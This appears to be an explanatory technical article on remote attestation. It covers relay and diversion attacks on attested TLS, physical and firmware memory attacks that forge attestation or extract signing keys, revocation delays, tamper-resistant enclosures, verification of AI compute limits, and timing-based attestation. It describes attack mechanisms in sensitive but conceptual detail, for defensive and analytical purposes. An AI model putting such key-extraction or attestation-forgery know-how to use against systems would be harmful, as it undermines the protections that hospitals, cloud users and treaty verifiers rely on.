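Parno also wrote the problem out in predicate logic and derived the contradiction that the same computer was both trusted and untrusted. The contradiction came from assuming that a TPM is in a computer whenever software on that computer reports that it is. In place of that assumption, the user needs either a direct path to the chip or a trusted person's word about which chip the computer contains.

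A dedicated port or button could provide the direct path, but manufacturers would have to add one. An ordinary USB port would not work, because software on the computer controls it. Alternatively, the manufacturer could print a hash of the TPM's public key on the case as a barcode, which a user could photograph and compare with the key the TPM presents. However, someone could cover the barcode on a public kiosk, and the hospital cannot photograph one in the cloud company's data centre. A company with an inventory of its machines' endorsement keys can compare the TPM's key with the inventory instead.

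### Attested TLS and its three variants

The hospital also needs to know where its connection ends. Its records travel over TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. In the opening handshake, the client picks a secret number *x* and sends g^x, and the server picks *y* and sends g^y. Both can then compute the shared secret g^(xy), but an eavesdropper cannot. The server also sends a certificate and signs the messages so far with the matching private key. Both sides derive their encryption keys from the shared secret and those messages.

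An ordinary certificate identifies the server by name and reveals nothing about its software. Attested TLS adds evidence, at one of three points:

| Variant | When the server provides evidence | What the evidence can refer to |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-handshake | Before the connection starts | The server's public key |
| Intra-handshake, or early | During the handshake | The key, the client's nonce and the messages so far |
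| Post-handshake | Over the finished encrypted connection | A secret derived from the whole handshake |

Cocos AI, a platform on which several parties can run AI on their combined private data, used the intra-handshake variant until 2026. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, explain how it worked. The client sent a 64-byte nonce in its first message. The confidential VM created a new key pair for that connection and asked the processor for a signed report containing

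```
SHA3-512(public key || nonce)
```

The client computed the same hash and compared the two. A match showed that software in a genuine TEE had supplied this public key in answer to this nonce, but not that the TEE was at the other end of the connection, because anyone else who obtained the private key could complete the handshake in its place.

### Seven bindings, none of which stops a relay

In a relay attack on attested TLS, the client accepts evidence from a genuine machine, but its encrypted connection ends at the attacker. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, a paper accepted at the ESORICS security conference, tested whether intra-handshake attestation can prevent this. They used ProVerif, a tool that treats the cryptography as unbreakable and searches for ways in which someone who controls the network could still violate a stated property.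 In simplified form, the property was:

```
if    a client accepts evidence E on a connection with secret s1
and   a server produced evidence E on a connection with secret s2
then  s1 = s2
```

They tested three versions of the secret. Level 1 uses the shared secret g^(xy), level 2 uses the key that encrypts the client's last handshake message, and level 3 uses the key that encrypts the client's data. A design that reaches one level also reaches those below it. All seven values they tried putting in the evidence failed at level 1.

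| Value in the evidence | Where designers used it |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, originally |
| Client's attestation nonce | – |
| Early exporter | – |
| Server's public key | – |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | – |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI up to version 0.8.2, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype and Meta's updated specification |
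| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An early IETF draft |

The client's TLS nonce is a random number that every TLS client sends, and the attestation nonce is a separate random number for the evidence. The early exporter is a value computed from the client's first message. An attacker can forward that message to a genuine TEE, which will then produce evidence with the right nonces and early exporter. Only the public key stops the attacker, because completing the handshake requires the matching private key. If that private key has leaked, the other values add no protection.

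The result led to CVE-2026-33697, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The security firm Trail of Bits had earlier reviewed Meta's system without finding the attack. In *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, Sardar (2026) notes that the firm did not use formal methods and cites the case as a reason to use them.

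### Does the attack assume too much?

For the designs that include a public key, the attacker has to steal the private key first. According to VulDB's *CVE-2026-33697 in cocos*, ways to do this include physical access, side channels and transient-execution attacks, which exploit the way processors run instructions ahead of time. Cocos AI's developers, Miladinovic and colleagues, replied, "If the private key never leaves the TEE, our protocol is secure", though they accepted that a design should not depend on a single assumption. They added that an attacker would have to both break the TEE's memory isolation and intercept the network connection.

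According to the minutes of the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* in March 2026, Ionuț Mihalcea of Arm raised a related objection, asking why the analysis covered only a leak of this one key. The question is fair, because an attacker who can read a TEE's memory can presumably also read the patient records in it, without relaying anything.

Sardar answered that a leak can be brief, and that a key can leak while someone is loading it into the TEE. Sardar and colleagues add that faulty software or poor randomness could make the key predictable, so an attacker would not have to break into the TEE. Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems, whose product the analysis had found vulnerable, cited Diffie-Hellman key exchange, the g^(xy) method above, as a counterexample to the idea that leaking a private key compromises everything. TLS 1.3 uses that method partly so that someone who steals a server's long-term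 key still cannot decrypt its earlier connections.

The attack probably matters more the longer a stolen key stays useful. Cocos AI made a new key for every connection, so a thief had to extract it during the handshake. If a service kept one key for months, a single leak would let the thief impersonate the attested server on new connections until the key expired.

The severity score is also debatable. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists a second assessment, from April, which assumes local access, some existing privileges and a difficult attack. Under the standard formula, those ratings give a score of 6.3, or medium severity. Sardar and colleagues compare their score of 7.5 with lower scores for several attacks on processors and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. That comparison seems weak, because the attacker may have stolen the key by attacking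 the processor.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, draws the narrower conclusion that the flaw is in how these products tie evidence to a connection and does not affect the hardware root of trust. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but the formal analysis supports this conclusion.

### Which products changed

Sardar and colleagues first reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025. By September 2026 the products stood as follows:

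| Product | What happened |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the attack in February and moved the evidence to after the handshake in version 0.9.0 |
| Confidential Computing Consortium prototype | Its maintainers archived it in July |
| Privasys | Archived its intra-handshake code on 4 September and moved to post-handshake attestation |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Published an advisory in July, but Sardar and colleagues still called it vulnerable |
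| Meta's Private Processing | Added the public key to its specification, but Sardar and colleagues still called it vulnerable |

Further advisories followed. In August, Cocos AI disclosed that its code for AMD machines could accept evidence whose report-data field was empty or missing, and rated the flaw 9.1. Such evidence contains no binding for the verifier to check, so this flaw is worse than the original problem, and it does not depend on stolen keys.

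Sardar and colleagues count all these advisories against intra-handshake attestation, but some look like ordinary programming or policy mistakes that a post-handshake design could also contain. For example, the highest-scoring one concerns Contrast's generated policies, which failed to detect some substituted software images.

### Why the session secret exposes a relay

An example with small numbers shows what changes when the evidence depends on the shared secret. In this example, g is 5, and each side keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. The client picks 6 and sends 8, the remainder of 5^6. The server picks 15 and sends 19, the remainder of 5^15. Both then compute the shared secret, 2.

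Now an attacker with the number 3 stands between them and sends 10 to each side. The client and the attacker share the secret 6, while the server and the attacker share 5. If the TEE puts a hash based on 5 in its evidence, the client sees that it doesn't match a hash based on 6 and rejects the evidence. Stealing the private key for the server's certificate doesn't help the attacker, because that key doesn't affect either secret. With numbers of realistic size, the attacker cannot feasibly make the two secrets equal.

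TLS 1.3 has a function for this purpose, called an exporter. It derives a value from the connection's secrets and the completed handshake without revealing the secrets. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, describe how Cocos AI now uses it. After the handshake, the client sends a nonce over the encrypted connection, and the confidential VM requests a report containing

```
Hash(public key || Exporter(label, nonce))
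```

The client computes the same value from its side of the connection. An attacker in the middle has two connections with different exporter values, and the genuine TEE will sign only the value from its own connection. Oina and Miladinovic call this level 2 binding. Sardar and colleagues believe post-handshake attestation can reach level 3, because by then both sides have the keys that encrypt application data and the client has authenticated the server. They doubt that intra-handshake attestation can reach level 3 without breaking other properties of TLS.

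With post-handshake attestation, the encrypted connection already works before the evidence arrives, so a careless application might send the records too early. Paul Wouters raised this problem at an earlier meeting of the IETF's group, according to the IETF's *SEAT*, and doubted that formal analysis could rule it out. Jonathan Hoyland found that if a server attests twice on one connection, the method that carries the evidence doesn't guarantee that both pieces came from the same device.

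### What the SEAT group has decided

The IETF set up the Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group to standardise attested TLS. Its charter (IETF, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*) limits the group to TLS 1.3 and its variant for datagrams. The group may add extensions but may not change existing TLS messages or how TLS derives its keys. This appears to exclude one remedy that Sardar and colleagues proposed, which reaches level 2 by modifying the message that contains the server's signature.

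There are two competing proposals. *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer et al., 2026) proposes sending evidence during the handshake, and now includes a later step for attesting again. The other proposal uses only the later step. Sardar co-authored the second proposal and is the main critic of the first. The argument for the second is that a long connection needs repeated attestation anyway, so evidence in the handshake only adds complexity. But evidence in the handshake lets a client refuse a bad server before the application has a connection to misuse.

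The chairs ruled that the first version of the early proposal was outside the charter. Sheffer argued in March that a revision had fixed this. Sardar replied that the revision still changed how TLS derives keys. The chairs chose to settle the use cases first and then judge the proposals against them. When they asked who had read the latest revision of the early proposal, 7 people said yes and 19 said no.

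By late September 2026, the group had adopted only the document on use cases and security goals as a starting point, according to the IETF's list of the group's drafts. It had not chosen a mechanism, and both protocol proposals were still the work of individuals.

### Session attestation without changing the application

Companies may not want to wait for a standard or modify their TLS software. In *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose TLSLatch, which works alongside an existing TLS connection.

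A program inside the confidential VM watches for the server's public value g^y and confirms that it came from an active connection on that VM. It then requests evidence containing a hash of that value. On the client's computer, a second program sends the first handshake message and holds everything after it. If the evidence matches the g^y that the client received, the program releases the held data and lets later traffic through. Otherwise it discards the held data, so the records stay on the client's computer.

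Only the TEE knows *y*, so an attacker who has stolen the service's certificate key still cannot compute the shared secret. If the attacker substitutes another g^y, the evidence no longer matches. Gu and colleagues support this with a written proof. The proof assumes that the VM's kernel and TLS library keep *y* inside the TEE, and it excludes the TLS shortcuts for resuming an earlier connection.

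They tested TLSLatch on a confidential VM with a processor from the Chinese company Hygon:

| Client | Time for a 1-kilobyte request | Extra time for 64 megabytes, compared with ordinary TLS |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 6.09 milliseconds | 4.6% |
| Windows | 13.04 milliseconds | 1.7% |
| macOS | 10.53 milliseconds | 0.4% |

For the small request, TLSLatch added 2.89 to 5.84 milliseconds. In a separate test with network round trips of up to 100 milliseconds, the extra time stayed near 4 milliseconds because the attestation runs alongside the handshake.

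Busy services would have more trouble because, as with SEV-SNP, reports are a bottleneck. Each one takes about 3.4 milliseconds, which limited TLSLatch to about 271 requests per second with 64 requests in progress. A batch mode covers many connections with one report and reached 2,894 requests per second, 94% of the rate without attestation. But it confirms connections only after about 4.5 seconds, and the client may have sent its data by then. For patient records, the hospital would need the slower mode, which uses a separate report for each connection.

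TLSLatch also requires the TLS connection to end inside the confidential VM. Many cloud services decrypt traffic at a gateway first, so they would have to change that arrangement or add a second layer of encryption.

### Diversion to another genuine machine

Suppose an attacker has compromised another server with the same kind of chip and the same approved software, and redirects the hospital's connection to it. The evidence and the connection both belong to that server, so the session secret matches and every check described above can pass. Researchers call this a diversion attack. In a relay attack, by contrast, the evidence and the connection belong to different machines.

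Preventing either relay or diversion does not prevent the other. Sardar and colleagues began their relay analysis with a model in which they had already fixed diversion, and relay still succeeded. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a separate goal for each attack. Tying evidence to the connection prevents relay, and tying it to an identifier that the infrastructure provider assigned to the machine prevents diversion.

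By itself, TLSLatch ties evidence to the connection but not to the right machine. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who has the service's certificate key and a compromised TEE could still obtain the data if the client's policy accepts that TEE. A policy that accepts any genuine AMD chip gives such an attacker many machines to choose from.

A stricter policy would accept only listed chips, but participants in the IETF's discussions asked how a relying party would get the right identifiers. This is Parno's question about which chip is in the computer, applied to a data centre. The cloud company could supply a list, but the hospital would then have to trust it to list only sound machines. The list would also have to change whenever the company moved the hospital's VM to another server for maintenance.

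## When the operator can open the machine and the verifier cannot

Suppose the cloud company gives the hospital an accurate list of its chips, and the hospital accepts evidence only from those chips. A technician in the data centre can still open a listed server. All the hospital's checks depend on a private key inside that server, and the company the hospital distrusts has physical possession of both.

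Remote attestation works only if an operator who holds the hardware can't get the attestation key. AMD keeps its attestation key inside the main chip. Intel's signing enclaves run on the main processor and keep their keys in main memory, on modules that plug into the motherboard. The processor encrypts that memory, so the keys are only as safe as the encryption.

Attacks on this memory used to look expensive. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone watching the wires between processor and memory could follow which addresses an enclave used. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), who developed a much cheaper attack, cite an earlier figure of about $170,000 for such equipment.

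### The memory attacks of 2024 and 2025

BadRAM, which researchers disclosed in late 2024, exploits a small chip on each memory module from which the computer reads the module's size. An attacker rewrites this chip so that the module appears larger than it is. The extra addresses then lead to the same physical memory as the real ones, so the attacker can use them to reach data that the processor protects at the real addresses. According to SecurityWeek, the equipment cost $10. Wilke reports in a doctoral dissertation that brief access to the memory modules was enough to forge AMD's attestation reports.

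Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot. Battering RAM's interposer redirects addresses much as BadRAM did, but can stay inactive to avoid detection. The interposers in WireTap and TEE.fail only record the encrypted data that passes through them.

| Attack | Target | Equipment | What the researchers extracted | What they could then forge |
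|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | SGX's provisioning key, and data from enclaves | SGX quotes and SEV-SNP reports |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Second-hand electronics | A machine's attestation key | SGX quotes |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel's provisioning certification key, and a program's signing key from an AMD confidential VM | SGX and TDX quotes |

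The cost figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, where several of the attack's developers work. One of them, De Meulemeester, writes in the abstract of a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk that the attack also let the team plant lasting backdoors in AMD's confidential VMs. Seto, Duran and colleagues (2025) attacked Intel's servers in *WireTap*. Extracting a key took them up to 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

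TEE.fail is the most serious of the three for anyone buying servers now, because it works on DDR5, the newer type of memory. Chuang and colleagues took Intel's key from a machine with the attestation status "UpToDate", meaning it had every available patch. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes but also requires control of the operating system's kernel. That requirement would stop many thieves but not the operator, who installs the kernel.

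AMD's attestation key never enters main memory, so TEE.fail did not extract it. Chuang and colleagues instead took a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography program, while it ran inside a confidential VM.

Battering RAM forged AMD's attestation reports without the signing key. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) explains that AMD's security processor stores each VM's launch measurement in an encrypted page of ordinary memory. An attacker who can write to that page can replace its contents with an older encrypted copy that contains a different measurement. The security processor then signs the wrong measurement with its genuine key.

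### Why the same data gives the same ciphertext

Intel's and AMD's servers use deterministic memory encryption. In simplified form:

```
ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, data)
```

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the memory receives the same ciphertext both times. Suppose the hospital's program keeps a patient's test result at one address. Someone recording the bus can't decrypt the result, but can tell whether it has changed. If they learn once which ciphertext means "positive", they can recognise it at that address from then on.

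A signing key leaks in a similar way. To sign a message, Intel's enclave picks a secret random number *k* and works through it a few digits at a time, reading an entry from a small table in memory at each step. TEE.fail matches the ciphertext of each read to an entry in the table, and so recovers *k*. The enclave computes its signature as

```
s = (h + r × d) / k
```

where *h* is the hash of the message, *d* is the private key and *r* is a number calculated from *k*. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Everyone can see *h*, *r* and *s*, so anyone who learns *k* can rearrange the formula:

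```
d = (s × k − h) / r
```

For example, suppose the arithmetic uses remainders after dividing by 23, and a signature has h = 2, r = 5 and s = 6. Someone who learns that k = 4 needs only this one signature to find the private key. They compute 6 × 4 − 2 = 22, so the key must be 9, because 5 × 9 = 45, which leaves a remainder of 22.

Intel's older SGX for personal computers resisted these attacks because its encryption also used a value that changed on every write, but it could protect at most 512 megabytes of memory. Intel dropped the changing value so that servers could protect up to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the encryption in existing chips.

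AMD's Zen 5 server processors have a feature that stops the hypervisor from reading a VM's ciphertext. It blocks software attacks, but an interposer reads the ciphertext directly from the wires.

### What a thief can do with one key

With an Intel provisioning certification key, a thief can certify an attestation key made in ordinary software and then sign quotes with it on any computer. The hospital's verifier would find nothing wrong. The certificates lead to Intel and describe a real chip, and Intel hasn't revoked them because nobody has discovered the theft. The thief signs the hospital's nonce as soon as it arrives and copies the expected measurements from the publisher's reference values. Tying the evidence to the TLS session doesn't help the hospital, because the thief's computer is at the other end of the connection and has the session's secrets.

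The thief could invent a thousand servers this way, but they would all share one chip's identifier, and a verifier that kept records might notice the repetition. If the thief forged only a few quotes for one valuable target, there would be little repetition to notice.

Chuang and colleagues tested this on real services. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, uses TDX so that users do not have to trust the people running its machines. They showed that an operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and profit by trading ahead of users without being detected.

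The researchers also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation without compromising a GPU. A verifier relies on the processor's evidence to tell which VM is using the GPU, so they used forged TDX evidence to present a GPU attestation from another computer as their own. They then ran two applications, one of them an interface to a language model, without TEE protection.

Better protection for Intel's signing enclaves would not have stopped every attack. On Secret, a blockchain that keeps its contracts' data private, the researchers took a key directly from the application's enclave without attacking the signing enclaves. That key gave them the master key for the whole network.

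### The manufacturers' reply

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model, the list of attacks a product is meant to resist. Intel (2025) responded similarly to WireTap and Battering RAM, declining to issue a vulnerability number and pointing to a 2021 paper in which it had already described the limits of its memory encryption. Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025).

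The manufacturers published these limits in advance, and the reply is partly reasonable for a rented server. A large cloud company guards its buildings and would lose a great deal if customers learned that its staff were stealing keys. The attacker would also have to open servers one at a time. But the hospital turned to confidential computing so that it would not have to trust the company's staff, and it still has to trust them not to attach a small circuit board. It also has to trust the company to resist if a government orders it to attach one.

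Intel now advises relying parties to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected, but they can't learn this from an attestation quote when the machine belongs to a stranger, who may be an adversary. This is a problem for the many blockchain networks that let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, wherever it is. Some of these networks dismissed physical attacks as laboratory work that required expensive equipment.

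Manufacturers can also fix some of the attacks they call "out of scope". AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes an attack that requires physical access and could let someone run their own code on the security processor. AMD put it outside the threat model but released firmware fixes and added a bit to the attestation report that shows whether a machine has them. AMD probably treated this flaw differently from TEE.fail because it could fix this one in firmware.

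### Attacks that need no opened case

BadRAM's method no longer always requires physical access to the memory. University of Birmingham's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access* (2026) describes an attack called Download More RAM, in which a script rewrites the memory's configuration chip. The attack works on some consumer memory from Corsair, G.Skill and ADATA, each of which left the chip unprotected on at least one product line. The researchers used it to read secrets from Windows' most isolated environments and to turn off antivirus software. The attack doesn't forge server attestation, and Windows machines with Secure Boot enabled are protected against its current form.

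*DisARMed* (Henes, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) used memory aliases on Arm processors to compromise both the Linux kernel and TrustZone from an ordinary user program. Many phones keep their attestation keys in TrustZone, so the same approach might threaten those keys on vulnerable devices.

For confidential VMs, the more worrying attack is Fabricked, which Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) describe in *FABRICKED*. It requires control of the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware, which a cloud operator has and which AMD's threat model treats as untrusted. It works as follows:

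1. AMD's security processor protects confidential VMs with a table in main memory that records who owns each page.
2. When the server starts, malicious firmware changes how the chip routes data between its parts.
3. The security processor writes the table's starting entries, but the altered routing sends them elsewhere. It then continues as if the table were ready.
4. The hypervisor can now read and change the VM's memory, turn on debugging and forge attestation reports.

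Giersfeld and colleagues found a second flaw of this kind, which they call BreakFAST. They made the security processor change the settings of other parts of the chip, which turned off a check on devices' access to VM memory. The attack takes 1 to 25 milliseconds and works on two generations of AMD processors.

An operator could run either attack on thousands of servers without sending anyone into the building. However, AMD could fix Fabricked, which Schlüter and colleagues reported in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists firmware updates from late November and December for its main server processors, along with the minimum versions that verifiers should require, such as 5 on the EPYC 9005 series. An attacker who has extracted a Milan chip's secret seed could presumably still get past this requirement.

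| | TEE.fail | Fabricked |
|---|---|---|
| Access required | The opened server and its kernel | The hypervisor and motherboard firmware |
| Number of machines | One interposer per machine | Potentially a whole fleet |
| Can an update fix it? | No | Yes |
| How a verifier can respond | Accept only chips in places it trusts | Require the fixed firmware version |

### Patches and revocation take time

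A fix protects the hospital only after the cloud company installs it and the hospital's verifier starts rejecting the old version. *SGX.Fail*, a 2022 survey by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, measured how long motherboard makers took to release updates that fix SGX flaws. Across six manufacturers and six serious flaws, updates covered half of the manufacturers' product lines about 52 days, on average, after a flaw became public. Owners then had to install the updates, often by hand.

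During that time, a service has to choose between rejecting many honest users and accepting machines with a known flaw. PowerDVD, a program that plays high-definition Blu-ray discs on PCs, accepted machines that Intel's service had marked as out of date. The researchers could therefore extract attestation keys from old machines that were vulnerable to known attacks and use those keys to obtain the discs' decryption keys.

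The Secret network had a similar problem three years before TEE.fail. Intel had not yet retired the versions affected by a known flaw, so the researchers could register a vulnerable server with the network and extract the copy of the master secret that it received. Secret then blocked vulnerable machines, but this could not restore the privacy of transactions that the old master secret had protected. The hospital would have the same problem, because revoking a key doesn't make patient records private again once someone has copied them.

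An attacker could also target revocation. With the group signatures SGX used at the time, each check took longer as the list of revoked machines grew. Van Schaik and colleagues estimated that someone could spend $36 million to compromise and publish the keys of 720,000 machines, after which attesting a machine in the same group would take about an hour. Intel later moved to ordinary certificates, which removed this weakness.

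### Encryption that changes and memory that detects replay

The direct remedy for TEE.fail is to include a counter in the encryption and increase it at every write:

```
ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, counter, data)
```

Writing "positive" twice now produces two unrelated ciphertexts. But with an 8-byte counter for each 64-byte block of data, a terabyte of memory needs 128 gigabytes of counters, far too much to fit inside the processor.

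If the counters are in main memory, an attacker can put back an old block with its old counter. An integrity tree detects this. Each block has a keyed checksum that depends on its counter, a higher counter covers each group of counters, and so on up to a single value inside the processor. Even an attacker who puts back old contents for all of main memory can't change that value, so the checksums won't match.

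The overhead grows with the amount of memory. If each node covers eight below it, protecting 512 megabytes takes 8 levels and protecting a terabyte takes 12. Each read or write may require extra memory accesses at several of these levels, although the processor can avoid some of them by caching recently used nodes. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, says performance was part of the reason Intel discontinued the older SGX, and considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes.

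Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors can store a cryptographic checksum with encrypted memory. Intel says this gives additional protection against attacks that use aliases, such as Battering RAM. A checksum doesn't hide repeated ciphertexts, so it is unlikely to stop an attacker who only reads memory.

### Enclosures that erase their keys

Banks have long used hardware security modules designed on the assumption that attackers may be inside the owner's building. The most protected models wrap the circuit board in a mesh of fine conductors. If someone drills through the mesh, or if sensors detect an abnormal temperature or voltage, the module erases its keys, so an attacker who reaches the intact circuit finds no keys on it.

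This is much harder for a server. The enclosure must cover the processor, its memory and the wires between them, and still let out the heat of chips that can each use hundreds of watts. It needs a battery so that an attacker can't disable the sensors by cutting the power. Technicians can't replace a failed memory module without destroying the keys, and a false alarm takes the machine out of service. A small module that holds only keys avoids most of these problems, but it leaves the patient records outside the enclosure.

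### Guarded sites and lists of chips

A cheaper approach is to keep attackers away from the machine, with guards or even by putting it in orbit. The verifier then needs to know that the evidence came from a guarded machine, which ordinary attestation doesn't show. Several schemes try to supply this:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Which machines it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | SEV-SNP |
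| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM | TEEs on machines with a physical or virtual TPM |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm CCA |

In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, an organisation signs a certificate for the permanent identifier of each chip it owns. The verifier appraises the evidence as usual, then checks that the identifier in the evidence matches one of these certificates. A key stolen from a chip the organisation does not own fails this check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that chip's identifier. The check also helps against diversion to a compromised machine outside the organisation.

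In tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. The TPM-based scheme takes about 300 milliseconds for a quote from a virtual TPM and 550 from a physical one. An organisation can also withdraw a certificate when it sells a machine or suspects a theft, without waiting for the chip's manufacturer.

Sakurai assumes that attackers can't reach the organisation's own machines. The certificate shows that the organisation registered the chip, but not that the chip is still in the guarded building or that nobody has opened the server. If the hospital distrusts the cloud company, a certificate signed by that company adds little. An independent body could inspect the site and sign the certificate instead. Measuring response times can also sometimes establish a maximum distance to the machine.

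Inspectors could miss an attack that ended long before they arrived. A technician could attach an interposer, take the key in a few minutes and remove the device. The server would then look normal, but the stolen key would still work. Inspectors would need seals that show whether anyone has opened the case, or cameras that record continuously, controlled by someone other than the operator. Apple's photographs of server components can reveal an altered part before installation, but they don't show what happens to a server years later.

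### When the owner is the party being checked

A cloud company wants to keep the hospital as a customer, but in some proposals for AI governance, the machine's owner may have a strong reason to deceive the verifier. Suppose two countries agree to limit how much computation can be used to train an AI model. Each wants evidence about the other's data centres, but neither wants foreign inspectors to see its models or data.

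*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. The chips' owner would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would later check that those records account for the snapshots. Inspectors would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly assemble a large number of unregistered chips.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) go further in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, proposing to put a separate "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip and seal both in a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor would monitor how the owner uses the chip and could enforce agreed rules, such as a limit on training. It could then sign a statement that the owner had kept to the limit, without revealing the model. The design would be open source so that both countries could examine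 it, and they could update the rules as AI changes.

The enclosure must withstand stronger attacks here than in a bank, because the owner has plenty of time and thousands of chips to practise on, and can afford to destroy many of them. A government may also have laboratories that can examine and alter circuits inside a chip. The enclosure must protect the connection between the two processors as well as the keys. If the owner could cut that connection and feed the guarantee processor data from an idle chip, the processor would put a genuine signature on a false total.

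Making cheating slow and visible may be enough. Suppose a secret training run needs 10,000 chips. If each chip has its own key and must report separately, the owner has to defeat 10,000 enclosures. At three minutes each, the time reported for TEE.fail, one technician could do this in 500 hours. If each took a week in a specialised laboratory, one laboratory would need almost 200 years. This reasoning fails if one secret, such as the manufacturer's signing key, can be used to authenticate all the chips.

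Random inspection would raise the cost further. If the owner has altered a fraction *f* of the chips and inspectors examine *n* chosen at random from a large number, the chance of finding at least one is about

```
1 − (1 − f)^n
```

If 1% of the chips have been altered, inspectors who examine 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. This assumes that they can always recognise an altered chip, so an enclosure must leave lasting signs of a break-in as well as erase its keys.

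The owner also has reason to be suspicious, because a sealed device that can stop a country's AI chips might contain a hidden way for a foreign government to stop them at will. Publishing the design helps only if both sides can confirm that the factory followed it, perhaps by choosing finished chips at random and taking them apart.

Both sides would need new hardware for this. AI servers already in use don't have such enclosures, and their operators can open them. An agreement that covered those servers would have to depend mainly on inspectors, cameras and records of chip sales, because a determined owner could falsify the attestation.

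## What response time can prove about a machine and its location

An operator who has extracted a server's keys can forge its signatures but can't send a signal faster than light, so a verifier can sometimes learn something from how long an answer takes. Researchers have used response times to check the software on devices without protected hardware and to calculate the maximum distance to a machine. The distance check works better over long distances, and US lawmakers want to apply it to exported AI chips.

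### A checksum that tampering slows down

Many cheap devices have no TPM and nowhere safe to keep a key. If a verifier asks such a device to hash its own program, malware can keep a copy of the original program and hash that instead. SWATT, which Seshadri, Perrig and colleagues published in 2004, is designed to make this trick take measurably longer.

The verifier sends a random challenge, from which the device generates a sequence of memory addresses in an unpredictable order. The device reads the byte at each address and mixes it into a running checksum:

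```
address  = next pseudorandom address, generated from the challenge
checksum = Mix(checksum, memory[address])
```

Malware that has altered part of the memory must check before every read whether the address falls in that part and, if it does, read from a saved copy of the original contents instead. In SWATT's implementation on an 8-bit processor, one pass through the checksum loop took 23 cycles and this check added 3, so a tampered device was 13% slower. The verifier rejects even a correct checksum if it arrives later than a clean device would have sent it.

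Because the order is random, the device reads some bytes many times before it reaches the last one. With 16,384 bytes of memory, it needs about 168,000 reads on average to cover them all. At 8 million cycles per second, a clean device would take 484 milliseconds and a tampered one 547, so the verifier has to detect a difference of 63 milliseconds.

Many of the same researchers extended the idea to PCs in 2005 with Pioneer. A PC's processor works on several instructions at once, so an attacker's extra instructions might run in idle moments without adding any time. Pioneer's checksum code therefore keeps the processor as busy as possible. It also mixes in the address of the current instruction, so an altered copy of the code elsewhere in memory gives the wrong answer unless the attacker corrects the address, which takes extra time. After the checksum passes, the same code hashes a program and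 starts it.

Caulfield and colleagues note that software-based attestation depends on strong assumptions about the attacker and the system. The verifier must know the device's exact processor and clock speed, and the device must get no help from another computer. The checksum code must also be close to the fastest possible. If an attacker got SWATT's loop to run in 20 cycles, adding the three-cycle test would bring it back to 23, and the verifier would not notice the change. Nobody has a general method for proving that code cannot be made faster.

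### Attacks on the method, and two later tests

In 2009, Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues showed on real sensors that malware could pass such checks in other ways. In one attack, the malware moved into data memory when a request arrived and restored the original program, so the checksum ran normally over clean program memory and gave the correct result. The malware then reinstalled itself by chaining fragments of the legitimate program. In another attack, the malware compressed the original program to make room for itself and decompressed it as the checksum read it.

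Checking data memory as well would prevent the first attack. But data memory changes constantly, so the device would first have to overwrite it with values the verifier knows. Perrig and van Doorn, two of SWATT's designers, disputed the 2009 results in a published refutation.

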